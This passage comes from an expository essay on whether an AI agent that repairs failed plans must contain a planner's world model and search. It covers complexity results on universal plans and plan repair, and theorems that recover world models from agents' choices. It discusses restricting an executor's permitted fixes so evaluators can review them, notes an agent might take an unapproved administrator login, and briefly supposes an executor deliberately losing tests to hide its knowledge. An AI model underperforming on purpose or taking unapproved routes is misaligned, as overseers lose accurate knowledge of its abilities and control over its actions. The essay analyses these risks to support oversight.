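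They recommend this strict form of repair only where dropping a planned step causes problems of its own. An approved plan is one example. A company that insists on changing the approved steps as little as possible may need an executor with more search ability than one that simply replans. Asking the executor to keep whatever steps it conveniently can is less demanding, and they say the existing systems did this.

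### A ready-made response to every situation

All this assumes that the executor works out its repair after the failure. It might instead carry a universal plan, which Schoppers proposed in *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments*. A planner builds the plan as a table from descriptions of the actions, and what happens in the world determines which part of the table the robot uses. Ginsberg expected such tables to grow exponentially with the number of facts.

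Schoppers (1989), in *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches*, replied to Ginsberg that storing reactions trades memory for speed, and that both extremes are undesirable. Schoppers (1994), in *Estimating Reaction Plan Size*, then objected that Ginsberg's count treats all combinations of facts as possible. N blocks on a table have roughly Nᴺ arrangements, but the size of Schoppers's universal plans for them grew only as N³, because a rule could refer to "the block on top" instead of naming each block.

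Ginsberg had suggested that stacking nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake" would be too much for a table to handle, since it would have to cover more than 9! (362,880) situations. David Chapman, who co-wrote *What are plans for?*, responded in *Penguins Can Make Cake* (1989) with Blockhead, a working program that copies a stack of lettered blocks, starting from any arrangement. The demonstration used 45 blocks, with about 10⁵⁶ possible arrangements, and a circuit of 152 logic gates made the program's decisions.

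Blockhead places a few markers on the scene. One marks the block to copy next, and another marks a block with the same letter. Blockhead moves any blocks on top of the second one to the table, one at a time, then puts the second block in place and moves up to the next letter. It doesn't matter which blocks were in the way, so the program has no world model in which to record them. Chapman adds that Ginsberg's counting argument, taken seriously, would also prove vision impossible, since the number of possible images is exponential in the number of pixels.

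Blockhead does not quite fit the definition of a universal plan, because its markers serve as memory. Its vision was also simulated, with direct access to the list of blocks. More importantly, stacking blocks is easy. Nebel and Koehler point out that there is a fast method for it if the plan doesn't have to be the shortest. Clearing all the blocks onto the table first always works, so no decision requires much foresight. The example shows that a large number of situations does not always require a huge lookup table, but it leaves open whether small lookup tables exist for harder problems. Chapman does not claim that they do, and says that this kind of program is good at getting about in the world but bad at solving problems.

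In *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers* (1989), Ginsberg found some common ground in the distinction between a table that covers every situation and a store of earlier planning results that covers some of them. The argument about the executor concerns the complete table, and neither side had settled whether one of manageable size could exist for planning problems. Planning problems are far from typical functions because a short list of actions describes the whole domain, and a clever compression might exploit that.

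### Logic puzzles as starting states

Jonsson and Bäckström, in *On the Size of Reactive Plans*, and later Jonsson, Haslum and Bäckström, in *Towards Efficient Universal Planning*, replaced the count with a theorem. They first tightened the definition. For any state, their universal plan gives an action that is possible there, or reports that the goal is reached, or gives up. They then list three properties one would want:

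- It is complete: whenever the goal can be reached from the present state, following the universal plan reaches it.
- It is fast: the time to look up an action grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the domain, such as its square or cube.
- It is compact: its size, together with any working memory, stays within a similar limit.

No method provides all three for every planning domain, unless a structure called the polynomial hierarchy collapses.

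The proof again uses the host and the guests, but now the puzzle is in the starting state. With n guests there are 2n basic statements, since each guest comes or stays away. A condition joins three of them with "or", so there are (2n)³ = 8n³ possible conditions. The domain has the fact "this condition is met" for each condition, and the facts "invited" and "left out" for each guest. The host may invite anyone who has not been left out, leave out anyone who has not been invited, and mark a condition as met once one of its three statements is true. The goal is that all 8n³ conditions are met.

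Each puzzle has a starting state in which nobody has been invited or left out yet, and every condition that isn't part of the puzzle counts as already met. The host can reach the goal from there exactly when some guest list satisfies the puzzle's conditions. Nothing is ever undone, so with n guests the host takes at most 8n³ + 2n steps, or 222 for three guests.

The actions and the goal are the same for every puzzle with n guests, and only the starting state differs, so one universal plan would have to solve them all. Someone with a puzzle could look up an action in the plan's table, perform it on paper, and repeat until they reached an entry marked success or failure. If the table were compact and each lookup fast, this would solve any such puzzle quickly.

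Each lookup has to be very good. Inviting Anna can't be undone here, so if every solution leaves her out, a complete table must never invite her, even at the first step, when nothing in the situation obviously counts against her. Whoever made the table must already have worked out the consequences of inviting her.

The theorem holds no matter how long it takes to build the table, and it covers any compact and fast mechanism, even one found by luck. The domain is about as simple as planning domains get, since each action has at most two preconditions and no action makes a fact false. Bart Selman showed earlier that, on a similar assumption, compact and fast tables can't always produce the shortest plans for stacking blocks. Such tables can't always solve Jonsson and Bäckström's puzzles even when the plan doesn't have to be the shortest.

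The polynomial hierarchy is a ladder of increasingly complicated questions. An example from the lowest rung is whether some guest list satisfies a set of conditions. One rung up, the question might be whether some list still works whichever guest falls ill. Higher still, it might be whether there is a list such that, whoever falls ill, some replacement keeps the party acceptable no matter whom the replacement brings. Each rung adds another alternation between "there is" and "for every". Richard Karp and Richard Lipton proved in the early 1980s that if a compact set of data prepared in advance made all lowest-rung puzzles fast to solve, the hierarchy would collapse, meaning that no rung would be harder than the second. Most theorists believe that each rung adds difficulty, though nobody has proved it.

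### Huge tables and hidden planners

The difficulty disappears if the universal plan is allowed to be either large or slow. A large plan can be a tree of yes-or-no questions, one for each fact, with the right action at the end of every branch. With thirty facts, finding the action takes thirty questions, but the tree has about a billion endpoints.

If speed does not matter, Jonsson and Bäckström use a planner. In each state it reaches, the planner finds a shortest plan to the goal and outputs only the first action. An observer would see a system reacting to its current state one action at a time, although it makes a complete plan at every step.

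The plans must be as short as possible. Otherwise the planner might return a plan that begins by freezing the old database and then, once it is frozen, return one that begins by unfreezing it. Each plan would be correct, but the agent would go back and forth forever. If every plan is as short as possible, each action reduces the number of remaining steps by one.

Rintanen points out that choosing only the next action is no easier than making the whole plan. Anyone who can always choose a correct next action can apply the choices to a model of the world and write down the results, which gives the whole plan. This applies even to a robot that repeatedly senses and acts without ever writing down a plan, where people sometimes expect the choice to be easier. Having the executor choose one action at a time therefore doesn't, by itself, make its task easier.

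The need for planning has one strange exception. Jonsson and colleagues consider domains in which every action can be reversed by another. Their universal plan for these domains lists the states reachable in one step and picks one at random. If the goal is reachable, this random walk eventually gets there, and after enough steps without success the system can give up with a small chance of error. The plan is compact and makes each choice quickly. It never compares sequences of actions, so it does no search in the usual sense.

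The difficulty now lies in the number of steps. On average, the walk needs at most as many steps as the number of states multiplied by the number of links between them, and for thirty facts this limit can exceed a billion billion. Some reversible domains have no short solutions whatever the method, and deciding whether a plan exists in them remains PSPACE-complete. The method would be disastrous for the database agent because its commands include deletions.

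### What the proofs leave open

A system that can repair everything can also plan everything, and this result requires no assumptions. No fast method exists for either task if P, the class of problems that fast methods solve, differs from PSPACE. Keeping approved steps makes repair harder than planning only if P differs from NP. The theorem on universal plans depends on the polynomial hierarchy not collapsing, which is the strongest of the three assumptions.

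Rintanen noted in 2016 that nobody had proved even the weakest of these assumptions. Whether P differs from NP is an unsolved Millennium Prize problem. The assumption that the polynomial hierarchy does not collapse is also unproved, because a proof of it would separate P from NP. If P turned out to equal PSPACE, planning would be solvable in polynomial time, and the equivalence between repair and planning would still hold.

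These hardness results concern the worst case. A method must be fast on every problem of a given kind, so a few contrived problems are enough to make the whole kind count as hard. Rintanen writes that real planning is often feasible anyway, because the plans people need are usually short, good rules of thumb exist, and with enough resources some acceptable plan is often trivial to find. Nebel and Koehler mention factories that plan the manufacture of a new part by editing the plan for a similar part, which works because similar designs have similar plans. They also cite a proof by Bylander that modifying a plan for a similar problem is easier on average than planning afresh, although they find its assumptions about the average problem questionable. Restricting the permitted repairs can make even the worst case easy, and how much time repair saves in practice has to be measured.

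A more serious gap for the argument about executors is that the proofs compare tasks and treat the system performing them as a closed box. The giant tree of questions can repair any failure, yet it has no world model and does no search while it runs. The tree's maker did the planning, and evaluators could in principle inspect the tree before it runs. The universal-plan theorem shows that such a tree is impractical for large domains that contain hard puzzles, but even there it limits only size and speed. It doesn't establish how a slow, compact system must reach its answers. The proofs therefore show that a system able to repair any failure can solve every problem that a planner solves. Showing that it contains a planner's world model and search would need a different kind of proof, because that is a claim about mechanism.

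The blank-page proof gives a full planner because it allows any goal. An executor assigned to one approved plan has one goal, and being able to reach it from any state would not automatically make the executor able to plan for others. Its task can still be hard, because the host's goal was the same in every puzzle and the difficulty came entirely from the starting state. But an agent that could always get the company onto the new server would be a planner for that one purpose, and anyone worried about what else it might do would need a further argument.

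Finally, none of these theorems applies to an executor that sometimes gives up when a repair exists. Jonsson and Bäckström warn against reading their result too negatively. They question only whether compact and fast universal plans can solve arbitrary problems, and they think it highly probable that such plans have great advantages in rapidly changing surroundings. The database agent could try a few prepared repairs and then message an engineer. Theorists would call it incomplete, because it would stop in situations where a cleverer agent could have finished the move. It could still respond correctly on almost every night the company actually has, and theorems about complete repair don't establish how much planning ability that takes.

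## Proofs about what a robust executor must know

According to the third step of the argument, repairing arbitrary failures requires both a planner's world model and its search. Theorems published since 2024 support the claim about the world model. They show that an observer could work out how the world responds to a sufficiently capable agent's actions by studying the agent's choices. The agent must therefore contain that information in some form, whatever its design.

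### Goals as bets

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved the best-known of these theorems in *General agents contain world models*. They describe the world as a finite set of states and actions, where P is the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. They assume that these probabilities stay the same over time, that the agent sees the whole state, and that it can get from any state to any other. The database move breaks the last condition, because no command brings the data back once both copies and the backup are gone. So for this theorem we assume that the agent has no commands that delete anything.

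A goal is a sequence of n sub-goals, where n is the goal's depth. Each sub-goal is to reach certain states or take certain actions now, at the next step or eventually. A goal can also join several sequences with "or", as when a maintenance robot has to either fix a machine or find an engineer.

The agent chooses each action from its goal and the history so far, without randomizing. Its failure rate δ measures how far it falls short of the best possible agent. For every goal up to depth n, it must satisfy

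chance of success ≥ (1 − δ) × best possible chance of success

If the best possible agent would succeed 80 percent of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 must succeed at least 72 percent of the time.

The proof uses goals that work like bets. Suppose the copying tool succeeds in 70 percent of its runs, and an observer wants to find out whether the agent knows this. The observer sets a goal that the agent can meet in two ways. Either it presses button A and then at most k out of ten runs succeed, or it presses button B and then more than k succeed. The agent can't influence the runs, so it should press the button for the likelier outcome. For k = 6, the probability of more than six successes is 65 percent, so the agent should press B. For k = 7, the probability of at most seven successes is 62 percent, so it should press A. From the value of k at which the agent switches buttons, the observer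 can infer that it acts on odds of about 70 percent. The observer only needs to see which button the agent presses first for each k, so nobody has to run the copying tool.

A less reliable agent may switch in the wrong place. With δ = 0.1 it still has to switch at seven, but with δ = 0.5 it could switch anywhere from six to eight, and the observer's estimate could be anywhere from 60 to 80 percent. In general, the switching point is at most 1/√(1 − δ) standard deviations away from the expected number of successes. Each attempt takes two sub-goals, one for making the attempt and one for its result, and pressing the button takes one more. For goals of depth n, the observer's estimate P̂ therefore satisfies

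|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.24 at depth n = 11 (5 attempts), 0.075 at n = 101 (50 attempts) and 0.024 at n = 1,001 (500 attempts).

Even an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible chance of success (δ = 0.9) reveals every P to within 0.071 at n = 1,001. Richens and colleagues conclude that any agent that can generalize to long tasks must have learned a model of its world.

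The guarantee is weakest for rare events. At n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error limit for a failure with a true probability of 0.001 is about 0.005, so the agent may act as though that failure never happens. Failures that nobody listed are often rare, and an agent can know nothing about them and still be consistent with the theorem.

### Agents that break the assumption

Richens and colleagues tried their method in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 random steps, with ten agents for each amount, and then offered them a simpler kind of bet, on a run of successes against a run of failures. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so its worst-case δ was 1, for which the theorem gives no guarantee.

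The method worked anyway. With the deepest goals, the recovered probabilities were off by an average of 0.031 for the agents with the most training and 0.155 for those with the least. The average error shrank roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the depth that the agents could handle at an average failure rate of 4 percent, as the formula would suggest for agents that meet its conditions.

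All of these agents were planners, though. Each built an explicit model from its training steps and used it to compute its choices. The observer's method had no access to that model, so the experiment shows that the method can recover a model from imperfect agents. It gives no evidence that an agent trained without an explicit model ends up containing one, which is the more surprising part of the claim.

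*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) gives a proof for agents that are good only on average. The average error in the recovered probabilities is at most the sum of two terms, one that shrinks with the square root of the number of attempts and one proportional to the average failure rate. But the average covers bets on every possible result of every action, so the agent still needs broad competence. Nayebi points out that no theorem of this type can show that an agent must tell apart situations that its goals never test.

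An agent might also try to hide its ignorance by acting at random. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, proved that this fails when δ is below one half. The threshold is one half because an agent that tosses a coin to choose its button always has at least half the best possible chance of success, and the observer learns nothing from its choices. Below the threshold, the observer can still recover the odds, but less precisely. With P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and 50 attempts, the error limit rises from 0.075 to about 0.12.

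Cifuentes's proof also needs fewer goals. The original theorem assumes competence at all goals of depth n, including those that join huge numbers of sequences with "or". For agents that don't randomize, two sequences per goal are enough. If the copying tool succeeds 70 percent of the time, the best agent will bet on three successes in a row (34 percent) over a single failure (30 percent), but on a single failure over four successes in a row (24 percent). Those two choices show that P is between 0.68 and 0.72. With goals like these, the error shrinks nearly in inverse proportion to their depth, which is faster than in the original formula.

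The result extends to worlds the agent sees only partly, if goals refer to the true states. Even an agent to which every state looks the same must know the odds if the true state determines whether its bets win. If goals referred only to what the agent sees, such an agent would not need to know anything about the world.

### Knowledge in patches

A more basic criticism is that realistic agents can't meet the original assumption for very deep goals. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved that for any failure rate δ below 1, a suboptimal, deterministic agent that looks only at the present state will exceed δ on some sufficiently deep goal. No bound below 1 on such an agent's failure rate holds at every depth, so using deeper goals won't necessarily make the recovered model as accurate as desired.

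They replace the single guarantee with separate ones. An agent that does well at bets on one result of one action must have accurate odds for that result, but its success doesn't show that it knows anything about the rest of the world. With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, their error limit at n = 101 is about 0.037, half the original limit, but it never falls below 0.031 however deep the goals are. An observer also needs a good independent estimate of P to check whether the guarantee applies before certifying that the agent knows P.

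One test used a maze with 625 states. The agent fetched a key and unlocked a door by nearly optimal routes when both were at places where its knowledge had passed the check. It often went round in circles when the task instead involved a pen and paper at places where its knowledge had failed.

An executor's knowledge could plausibly be patchy. The database agent could estimate accurately how likely copying, waiting and retrying are to work, yet have no idea what the administrator account can do. It would repair most failures well but still be far from a full planner.

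### One goal in a changing world

So far the goals have varied while the world stayed the same. In repair, the goal usually stays the same and the world differs from what the planner expected. For example, the company still wants its software on the new server, but the permissions are different.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, studied this case a year earlier. Their agent makes a single decision and has one fixed measure of success. The world consists of variables that influence one another, and outside changes can set a variable to a new value or shift it. The agent knows which change has occurred and must decide nearly as well as the best possible agent. If it can do this for every such change and every random mixture of changes, then in almost all worlds its decisions determine an approximate causal model of everything that influences success.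 A causal model records which variables affect which others, and how strongly, which makes it possible to predict the effects of interventions. The model is exact if the agent is optimal. If the agent is slightly worse than optimal, the model's errors grow in proportion to the shortfall, and weak causal links may be missing.

This proof also relies on finding the point at which a decision switches. In the paper's example, a doctor who sorts patients by risk moves to a ward where everyone has received a new treatment. Suppose that "high risk" is the better label by an unknown x points after that treatment, and that "low risk" is better by one point after another, well-understood change. An observer tells the doctor that the treatment was given with probability q and that otherwise the other change happened. On average, "high risk" is then better by qx − (1 − q) points, so the best doctor switches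 labels at q = 1/(1 + x). If the doctor switches at q = 0.25, the observer can infer that x is 3. By mixing many changes in this way, the observer can reconstruct how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms.

Richens and colleagues point out in the 2025 paper that adapting to a changed world takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same world. Suppose the copying tool loses its connection at exactly the moments when the backup service is busy. Either the busy service cuts the connection, or the lost connection sets off the backup service. An agent can predict the results of its usual commands equally well under both explanations, so it can pursue any goal without knowing which is true. But if an engineer switches off the backup service, the copying tool will become reliable only under the first explanation. An agent that has to cope with such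 changes needs to know which explanation is right.

### Which theorem fits an executor

The 2024 theorem seems the natural one for an executor with one approved plan, but three of its conditions fit badly. First, it assumes that the agent's decision does not affect the world, whereas an executor's actions change the servers. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) gives a proof that covers agents whose actions affect their environment, and shows how to apply it to sequences of decisions in environments the agent can only partly observe.

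The second condition is that the agent copes with every change to every variable. The theorem therefore supports the third step of the argument if "arbitrary" in that step is taken literally. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that copes with fewer changes to reveal less of the causal model. An executor that only has to handle full disks and dropped connections might need to know little about anything else.

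The remaining condition is that somebody tells the agent what has changed. Richens and Everitt defend it by arguing that adapting is easier with this information, so an uninformed agent needs at least as much knowledge as an informed one. But their agent must also decide without learning anything further in the changed world. An executor can often find out what is wrong by running the copying tool on one small table and reading the error message. The 2024 theorem does not establish how much an executor must know in advance if it can investigate first.

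In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) study a case closer to that of an executor facing an unannounced failure. Their agent doesn't know which of several worlds it is in and has only its own experience to go on. They prove that if two worlds require different actions in situations that look the same, an agent that does well in both must reach those situations with different memories in each world.

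In the database case, the copying tool might report the same missing permission in two worlds. In one, the payroll owner granted the permission this morning and it will take effect within the hour, so the agent should wait. In the other, nobody has granted it, so the agent should ask. Suppose the agent always reaches this point, delay itself causes no loss, and the agent's loss is at most a tenth of the loss from the wrong choice. The theorem then implies that the agent's memories in the two worlds must differ by at least 0.8, on a scale where 0 means every possible memory is equally likely in both worlds and 1 means no memory can occur in both.

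The result holds even if the agent has only one goal, which makes it the best fit for an executor with a single approved plan. It also requires the agent to remember very little, since one fact, "permission granted this morning", is enough to choose between waiting and asking. Yamin and colleagues say explicitly that their first theorem isn't enough to recover all the odds. Their second theorem is, but it assumes that the agent's memory also supports accurate values for many extra goals, each of which tests a prediction one step ahead. The conclusion follows largely from this assumption, since a memory that supports all those predictions is already close to being a world model.

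The 2025 theorem is more relevant to an executor that the company uses for every plan it approves, because that executor's goals vary as much as its surroundings do. But few real plans require anyone to bet on the number of successes in ten runs.

### The good regulator theorem

People often cite a much older result for the claim that a good controller needs a model. Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby's 1970 paper is titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system", but its theorem is weaker than that. As Richens and Everitt describe it, the theorem shows that there is a best regulator whose action depends in a fixed way on the system's state. Conant and Ashby call that dependence a model.

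The dependence can be trivial. If messaging an engineer is the best response to every possible failure at a company, an executor that always sends the message counts as a model of the servers, because it has a fixed response to each state. Yet it contains no information about the servers and couldn't be used to predict what any command would do.

The newer theorems avoid this problem by defining a model as a set of approximately correct predictions and giving a procedure for extracting them. They also require much more of the agent. Nayebi attributes the older theorem's weakness to control that looks only one step ahead, for which a constant response can be good enough. Richens and colleagues likewise prove that an agent pursuing only immediate outcomes need not contain a model.

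### Having a model and searching with it

None of the newer theorems shows that the agent searches. Richens and colleagues write that they prove the existence of a world model in the agent's behavior, "not its specific use (e.g. for planning)".

A lookup table can contain a model in the theorem's sense without calculating anything when the agent uses it. For the bets on the copying tool, someone could write down which button to press for each k from 0 to 10. An observer who read these eleven entries would find the switch at seven and could infer odds of about 70 percent. Whoever wrote the table had to know the odds, just as the maker of the giant tree of questions had to do the planning.

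The bets require little planning. Cifuentes points out that, after pressing the right button, the agent can move at random and still do as well as possible, because there is no time limit and it will eventually return to the right state often enough to complete all the attempts. The agent only has to reason about the first choice, where it calculates which branch is more likely. Cifuentes adds that the result might change if slowness counted against the agent. An executor with a frozen database has no time to wander, so it needs a skill that these goals don't test.

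An agent can also have a good model and plan badly with it. Lu and colleagues say that when an agent does poorly on their bets, they can't tell whether its model or its planning is wrong. An executor with its own aim could even lose bets about the administrator account on purpose. The theorems assume that the agent pursues the goals it is given, so they can't show that an agent that bets badly is ignorant.

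Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, distinguishes planning with a world model while acting from using the model beforehand to generate simulated experience, from which a policy (a rule for choosing actions) can learn. A policy trained on simulated experience may have learned a great deal about how the servers behave, yet it can choose commands on the night of the move without comparing any sequences of them.

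Still, a model is a large part of what a planner needs. Richens and colleagues note that someone with an accurate model can use it to find good actions for any well-defined goal without further experience of the world. If an executor contains such a model, adding a search program could turn it into a planner. But the model may be hard to extract. With thirty facts and twenty commands, there are more than 10¹⁹ probabilities to recover, and the method in the proof recovers them one at a time. For a large domain, the proof establishes that the information is present but gives neither the evaluators nor the executor a practical way to extract all of it. It also doesn't establish whether the executor already searches, which depends on what it computes between receiving the error message and choosing its next command.

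## Proofs about restricted repair: few kinds of fix, or few steps

The theorems so far concern executors that can repair any failure or pursue a very wide range of goals. In reply to the argument, a designer could give the executor a short list of permitted fixes or let it look only a few steps ahead. Either limit seems likely to make repair a much smaller job than planning. The mathematics supports this for the short list, but only if the company also controls where in the plan the fixes go. The support is weaker for limited foresight, because an executor can make up for it in other ways.

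### Measuring what a limit achieves

Complexity theory usually measures difficulty by the size of the whole problem. This is too crude for repair, since a company may have thousands of commands and a very long plan, yet allow only five kinds of fix. Parameterized complexity adds a second number, k, for whatever the designer keeps small. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if some method solves it in time at most proportional to

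f(k) · nᶜ

where n is the size of the problem, c is a constant, and f can be any computable function, however fast it grows. What matters is that k stays out of the exponent of n. With n = 1,000 and k = 10, a method that takes 2ᵏ · n² steps needs about a billion, which an ordinary computer manages in seconds. A method that takes nᵏ steps needs 10³⁰ and will never finish.

Theorists sort problems that seem to lack such a method into classes called W[1], W[2] and so on, up to W[P]. Each class includes the ones before it, and most theorists believe each is strictly larger than the last. A problem complete for one of these classes is probably not fixed-parameter tractable, though nobody has proved this. If P equaled NP, every problem in these classes would be fixed-parameter tractable.

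### A short list of commands

*Parameterized Complexity Results for Plan Reuse* (de Haan, Roubickova and Szeider, 2013) contains the most relevant results. It considers a system that is in one state but has a plan that works from another. The system may add steps before the old plan, after it, or both, all from a list of permitted actions. The steps added before the old plan must produce exactly the state from which that plan works. In the database case, the agent would obtain the missing permission and then resume at step four, with everything else as the planner expected.

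This kind of repair is fixed-parameter tractable when the parameter k is the number of permitted actions, because a few actions can reach only a few states from any starting point. A program can list those states and check whether the required state is among them.

The following count of possible states is an illustration, since De Haan and colleagues do not give one. An action always sets the same facts to the same values, so if the agent runs it several times, only the last run can affect the final state. For example, if the agent opens a connection, closes it, clears a cache, opens the connection again and clears the cache again, the final state is the one that the effects of "close, open, clear" would produce. The final state therefore depends only on which actions the agent has run and the order in which it last ran each of them. With five permitted actions, there is 1 way to run none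 of them, 5 ways to run one, 20 to run two, 60 to run three, 120 to run four and 120 to run all five, which makes at most 326 states.

Forty yes-or-no facts allow 2⁴⁰ states, or about 10¹². An executor with five commands can reach at most 326 of them from its current state, however capable it is. Evaluators could review all of these outcomes before the move begins.

With ten actions, the bound is nearly 10 million states. With fifteen, it exceeds the 10¹² states that exist, so it is no longer useful. A related result suggests that the list of actions must also be short compared with the number of facts. In *Time and Space Bounds for Planning*, Bäckström and Jonsson rely on the exponential time hypothesis, the conjecture that puzzles like the host's guest list take exponentially long in the number of guests. If it is true, many restricted kinds of planning take exponential time even when the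 number of actions grows only in proportion to the number of facts. They also found three kinds where finding the lowest-cost plan takes less than exponential time if the number of actions grows more slowly than the number of facts.

A company would probably count the kinds of fix on its list, whereas the theorem is about the number of individual actions. "Give an account access to a table" sounds like one kind of fix, but with 10 accounts and 200 tables it amounts to 2,000 actions. De Haan and colleagues note that planners usually face long lists of actions for this reason. A command such as "run a script" is worse, because it is a single entry on the list but has no fixed effects, so permitting it permits everything a script can do.

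The company can instead limit the facts that fixes may mention. Suppose fixes may check or change only whether the connection is up, whether the disk has space and whether the copying tool can read payroll. Three yes-or-no facts have eight combinations, so the fixes can produce at most eight states, no matter how many commands there are. This limit rules out the administrator login, which changes a fourth fact, whether the agent is logged in as administrator. Unfortunately, it also rules out a request to the payroll owner, unless the company adds "request sent" to the permitted facts. De Haan and colleagues prove that limiting the facts makes repair fixed-parameter tractable if each fact has only a few possible values. Limiting the number of settings is probably not enough when each has many possible values, since three settings with a thousand values each have a billion combinations.

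The blank-page proof still applies to an executor that can make every possible repair with its five commands, but it shows only that the executor is a full planner for a domain with those five commands. That is much less alarming than a full planner with unrestricted commands. De Haan and colleagues suggest that replanning after a failure is feasible when only a few actions are available. But their theorem covers only repairs that use actions on the list, so the company still needs a filter to enforce the list.

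### A cap on the number of steps

Suppose the company instead allows all fifty of the agent's commands but lets it add only a few steps. Repair is W[2]-complete when parameterized by k, the maximum number of added steps, even if those steps may go only before or after the old plan. This feels like the more natural limit, though, since a small repair leaves most of the approved plan alone.

The proof again starts with an empty old plan, and the state it works from is the goal itself. Repairing this plan with at most k added steps means finding a plan of at most k steps. Bäckström and colleagues had already shown, in *The Complexity of Planning Revisited* (2012), that this problem is W[2]-complete. To show that repair is no harder, de Haan and colleagues treat the whole old plan as one large action. A repair with k added steps then becomes an ordinary plan of k + 1 steps.

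The difficulty comes from having so many commands to choose from. Suppose the new server lacks thirty permissions, and the company grants permissions in fifty bundles, each with a different mixture. The agent may request three bundles. Each request is easy to make, and it is easy to check whether three given bundles cover all thirty permissions, but the agent still has to find the right three. This type of puzzle, known as hitting set, is a standard W[2]-complete problem.

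Searching for a repair is manageable in practice if the cap on steps is small. With fifty commands, there are 50³ = 125,000 sequences of three, which a program can check almost instantly. Each further step multiplies the number of sequences by fifty, so there are about 10¹⁷ sequences of ten, which would take some three thousand years to check at a million a second. Probably no method avoids this sort of growth in every case.

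However, a repair that is easy to find may still be unsafe for the company. The administrator login takes only two commands, so any cap high enough for the agent to do much useful work also allows the login. A low cap makes the login quicker to find, because there are fewer alternatives to try. The five-command list excludes the login unless someone adds it.

A cap on the number of steps helps much more if only one command can produce each effect. *A Complete Parameterized Complexity Analysis of Bounded Planning* (2013) proves that finding a plan of at most k steps is then fixed-parameter tractable. The method works out which steps a plan must contain. If a fact is missing, the plan must include the one command that makes it true, and any missing precondition of that command requires another particular command. The number of possibilities to try depends on the number of steps and hardly at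 all on the number of commands.

The database agent doesn't meet this condition, because both the payroll owner and the administrator account can give the copying tool access. If the company removes the administrator's command, only the payroll owner can grant access. This makes the search easier, and the executor no longer chooses between a route that the evaluators would accept and one that they would refuse. But de Haan and colleagues warn that large collections of actions very rarely meet the condition.

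### One permitted command in the middle of a plan

All these results assume that the executor repairs the situation first and then runs the old plan, or a continuous stretch of it, without interruption. De Haan and colleagues prove that repair becomes W[P]-complete if the executor may also insert up to k steps between the old ones, even if it has only one permitted command and that command affects only one yes-or-no fact. This result is the strongest argument against narrow vocabularies.

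An executor that has one command and adds steps only before the plan can reach two states, depending on whether it has run the command. Steps inserted in the middle of the plan, by contrast, can change what the plan's own steps do.

Suppose the approved plan is a long script with 100 optional steps, each turning on one feature of the new server. An optional step works only if an override switch is on, and the script turns the switch off just before each of these steps, so running the script as written turns on no features. The agent's only permitted fix is to turn the switch on. If it does this after the script turns the switch off but before the seventh optional step runs, the seventh feature comes on, and the script turns the switch off again before the eighth. The agent can therefore choose which features to turn on by choosing where to insert this command.

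The rest of the script reacts to that choice. One step might record that two features are compatible if both are on, another might start a service if a certain feature is off, and the last might mark the move as finished if all the earlier results were right. In the proof, these later steps imitate the gates of a logic circuit. An "and" step makes its fact true if all its inputs are true, and a "not" step makes its fact true if its input is false. Running the script therefore computes the circuit's output for the inputs the agent selected. To repair the plan, the agent has to find at most k inputs that make the output true, which is a standard W[P]-complete problem.

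The agent only turns on a switch, and the script does all the computing, but the agent has to predict what the script will compute. There are 161,700 ways to insert one command at 3 of the 100 places, and about 1.7 × 10¹³ ways to insert it at 10. An evaluator who looks only at the list of permitted fixes will see one harmless entry, but its possible effects depend on the plan around it.

The proof assumes that a step whose preconditions fail has no effect and the plan continues. The earlier plans did not use this convention. The database plan, for example, stops when the copying tool fails. The convention is plausible because real scripts contain many steps that run only under certain conditions, but the proof would not apply to a company that halted execution at every failed step.

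The table shows how much the position of the fixes matters. "Tractable" here means fixed-parameter tractable.

| What the designer keeps small | Fixes only before or after the old plan | Fixes anywhere in the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Number of permitted commands | Tractable | Probably intractable |
| Number of yes-or-no facts that the fixes mention | Tractable | Probably intractable |
| Number of added steps | Probably intractable (W[2]-complete) | Probably intractable |
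| All three | Tractable | Probably intractable (W[P]-complete) |

The database move is too short for any of this to be a problem. When the copying tool fails, an insertion can go in only three places, before steps four, five and six, so one permitted command gives eight options. For a plan with hundreds of conditional steps, the company would do better to require the executor to restore the expected state and then run the remaining steps unchanged. De Haan and colleagues show that repair stays tractable if this rule is relaxed to let the executor drop steps from the beginning or end of the old plan and resume from any state in which all the steps it keeps can run.

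### Looking only a few steps ahead

The other reply is to limit how far ahead the executor can plan. In the extreme case, the agent does as well as possible on goals about the very next state but may fail at all others. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent need not contain a world model in their sense.

The proof is simple. To choose well, the agent only has to know which action is most likely to produce a desired next state. If two copying tools are equally reliable, either is an optimal choice, whether both succeed 10 percent of the time or 90 percent. An observer who sees the agent choose one therefore can't narrow down the success rate at all, whichever set of states the agent wants to reach next.

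The agent may still need to know which tool is more reliable. If one tool succeeds 90 percent of the time and the other 10 percent, it must prefer the first, so it has to rank them correctly. A ranking is enough for choosing the next command, but not for calculating how a series of commands is likely to turn out.

The earlier formula gives only a weak guarantee for agents that can handle slightly longer goals. With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error limit is 0.75 for goals of depth 2 and 0.37 for goals of depth 5. Someone who always guessed 50 percent would never be wrong by more than 0.5, so the guarantee at depth 2 is worthless. The limit does not fall to 0.1 until depth 57. If the agent may choose at random, the corresponding formula from Cifuentes does not improve on 0.5 until depth 15.

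These figures limit what an observer can be sure of, and a short-sighted agent may know much more. Depth also differs slightly from lookahead, because it counts sub-goals rather than steps. "Eventually get access to payroll, then copy the data" has two sub-goals but might take dozens of commands. The theorem therefore supports the reply only in that it gives no reason to think an executor with short foresight must have a planner's world model.

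Such an executor could still choose a bad repair. Suppose it looks one step ahead for a command that puts the data on the new server. Copying fails, but loading the outdated backup achieves this in one step, so the executor loads it without foreseeing that the comparison in step five will fail.

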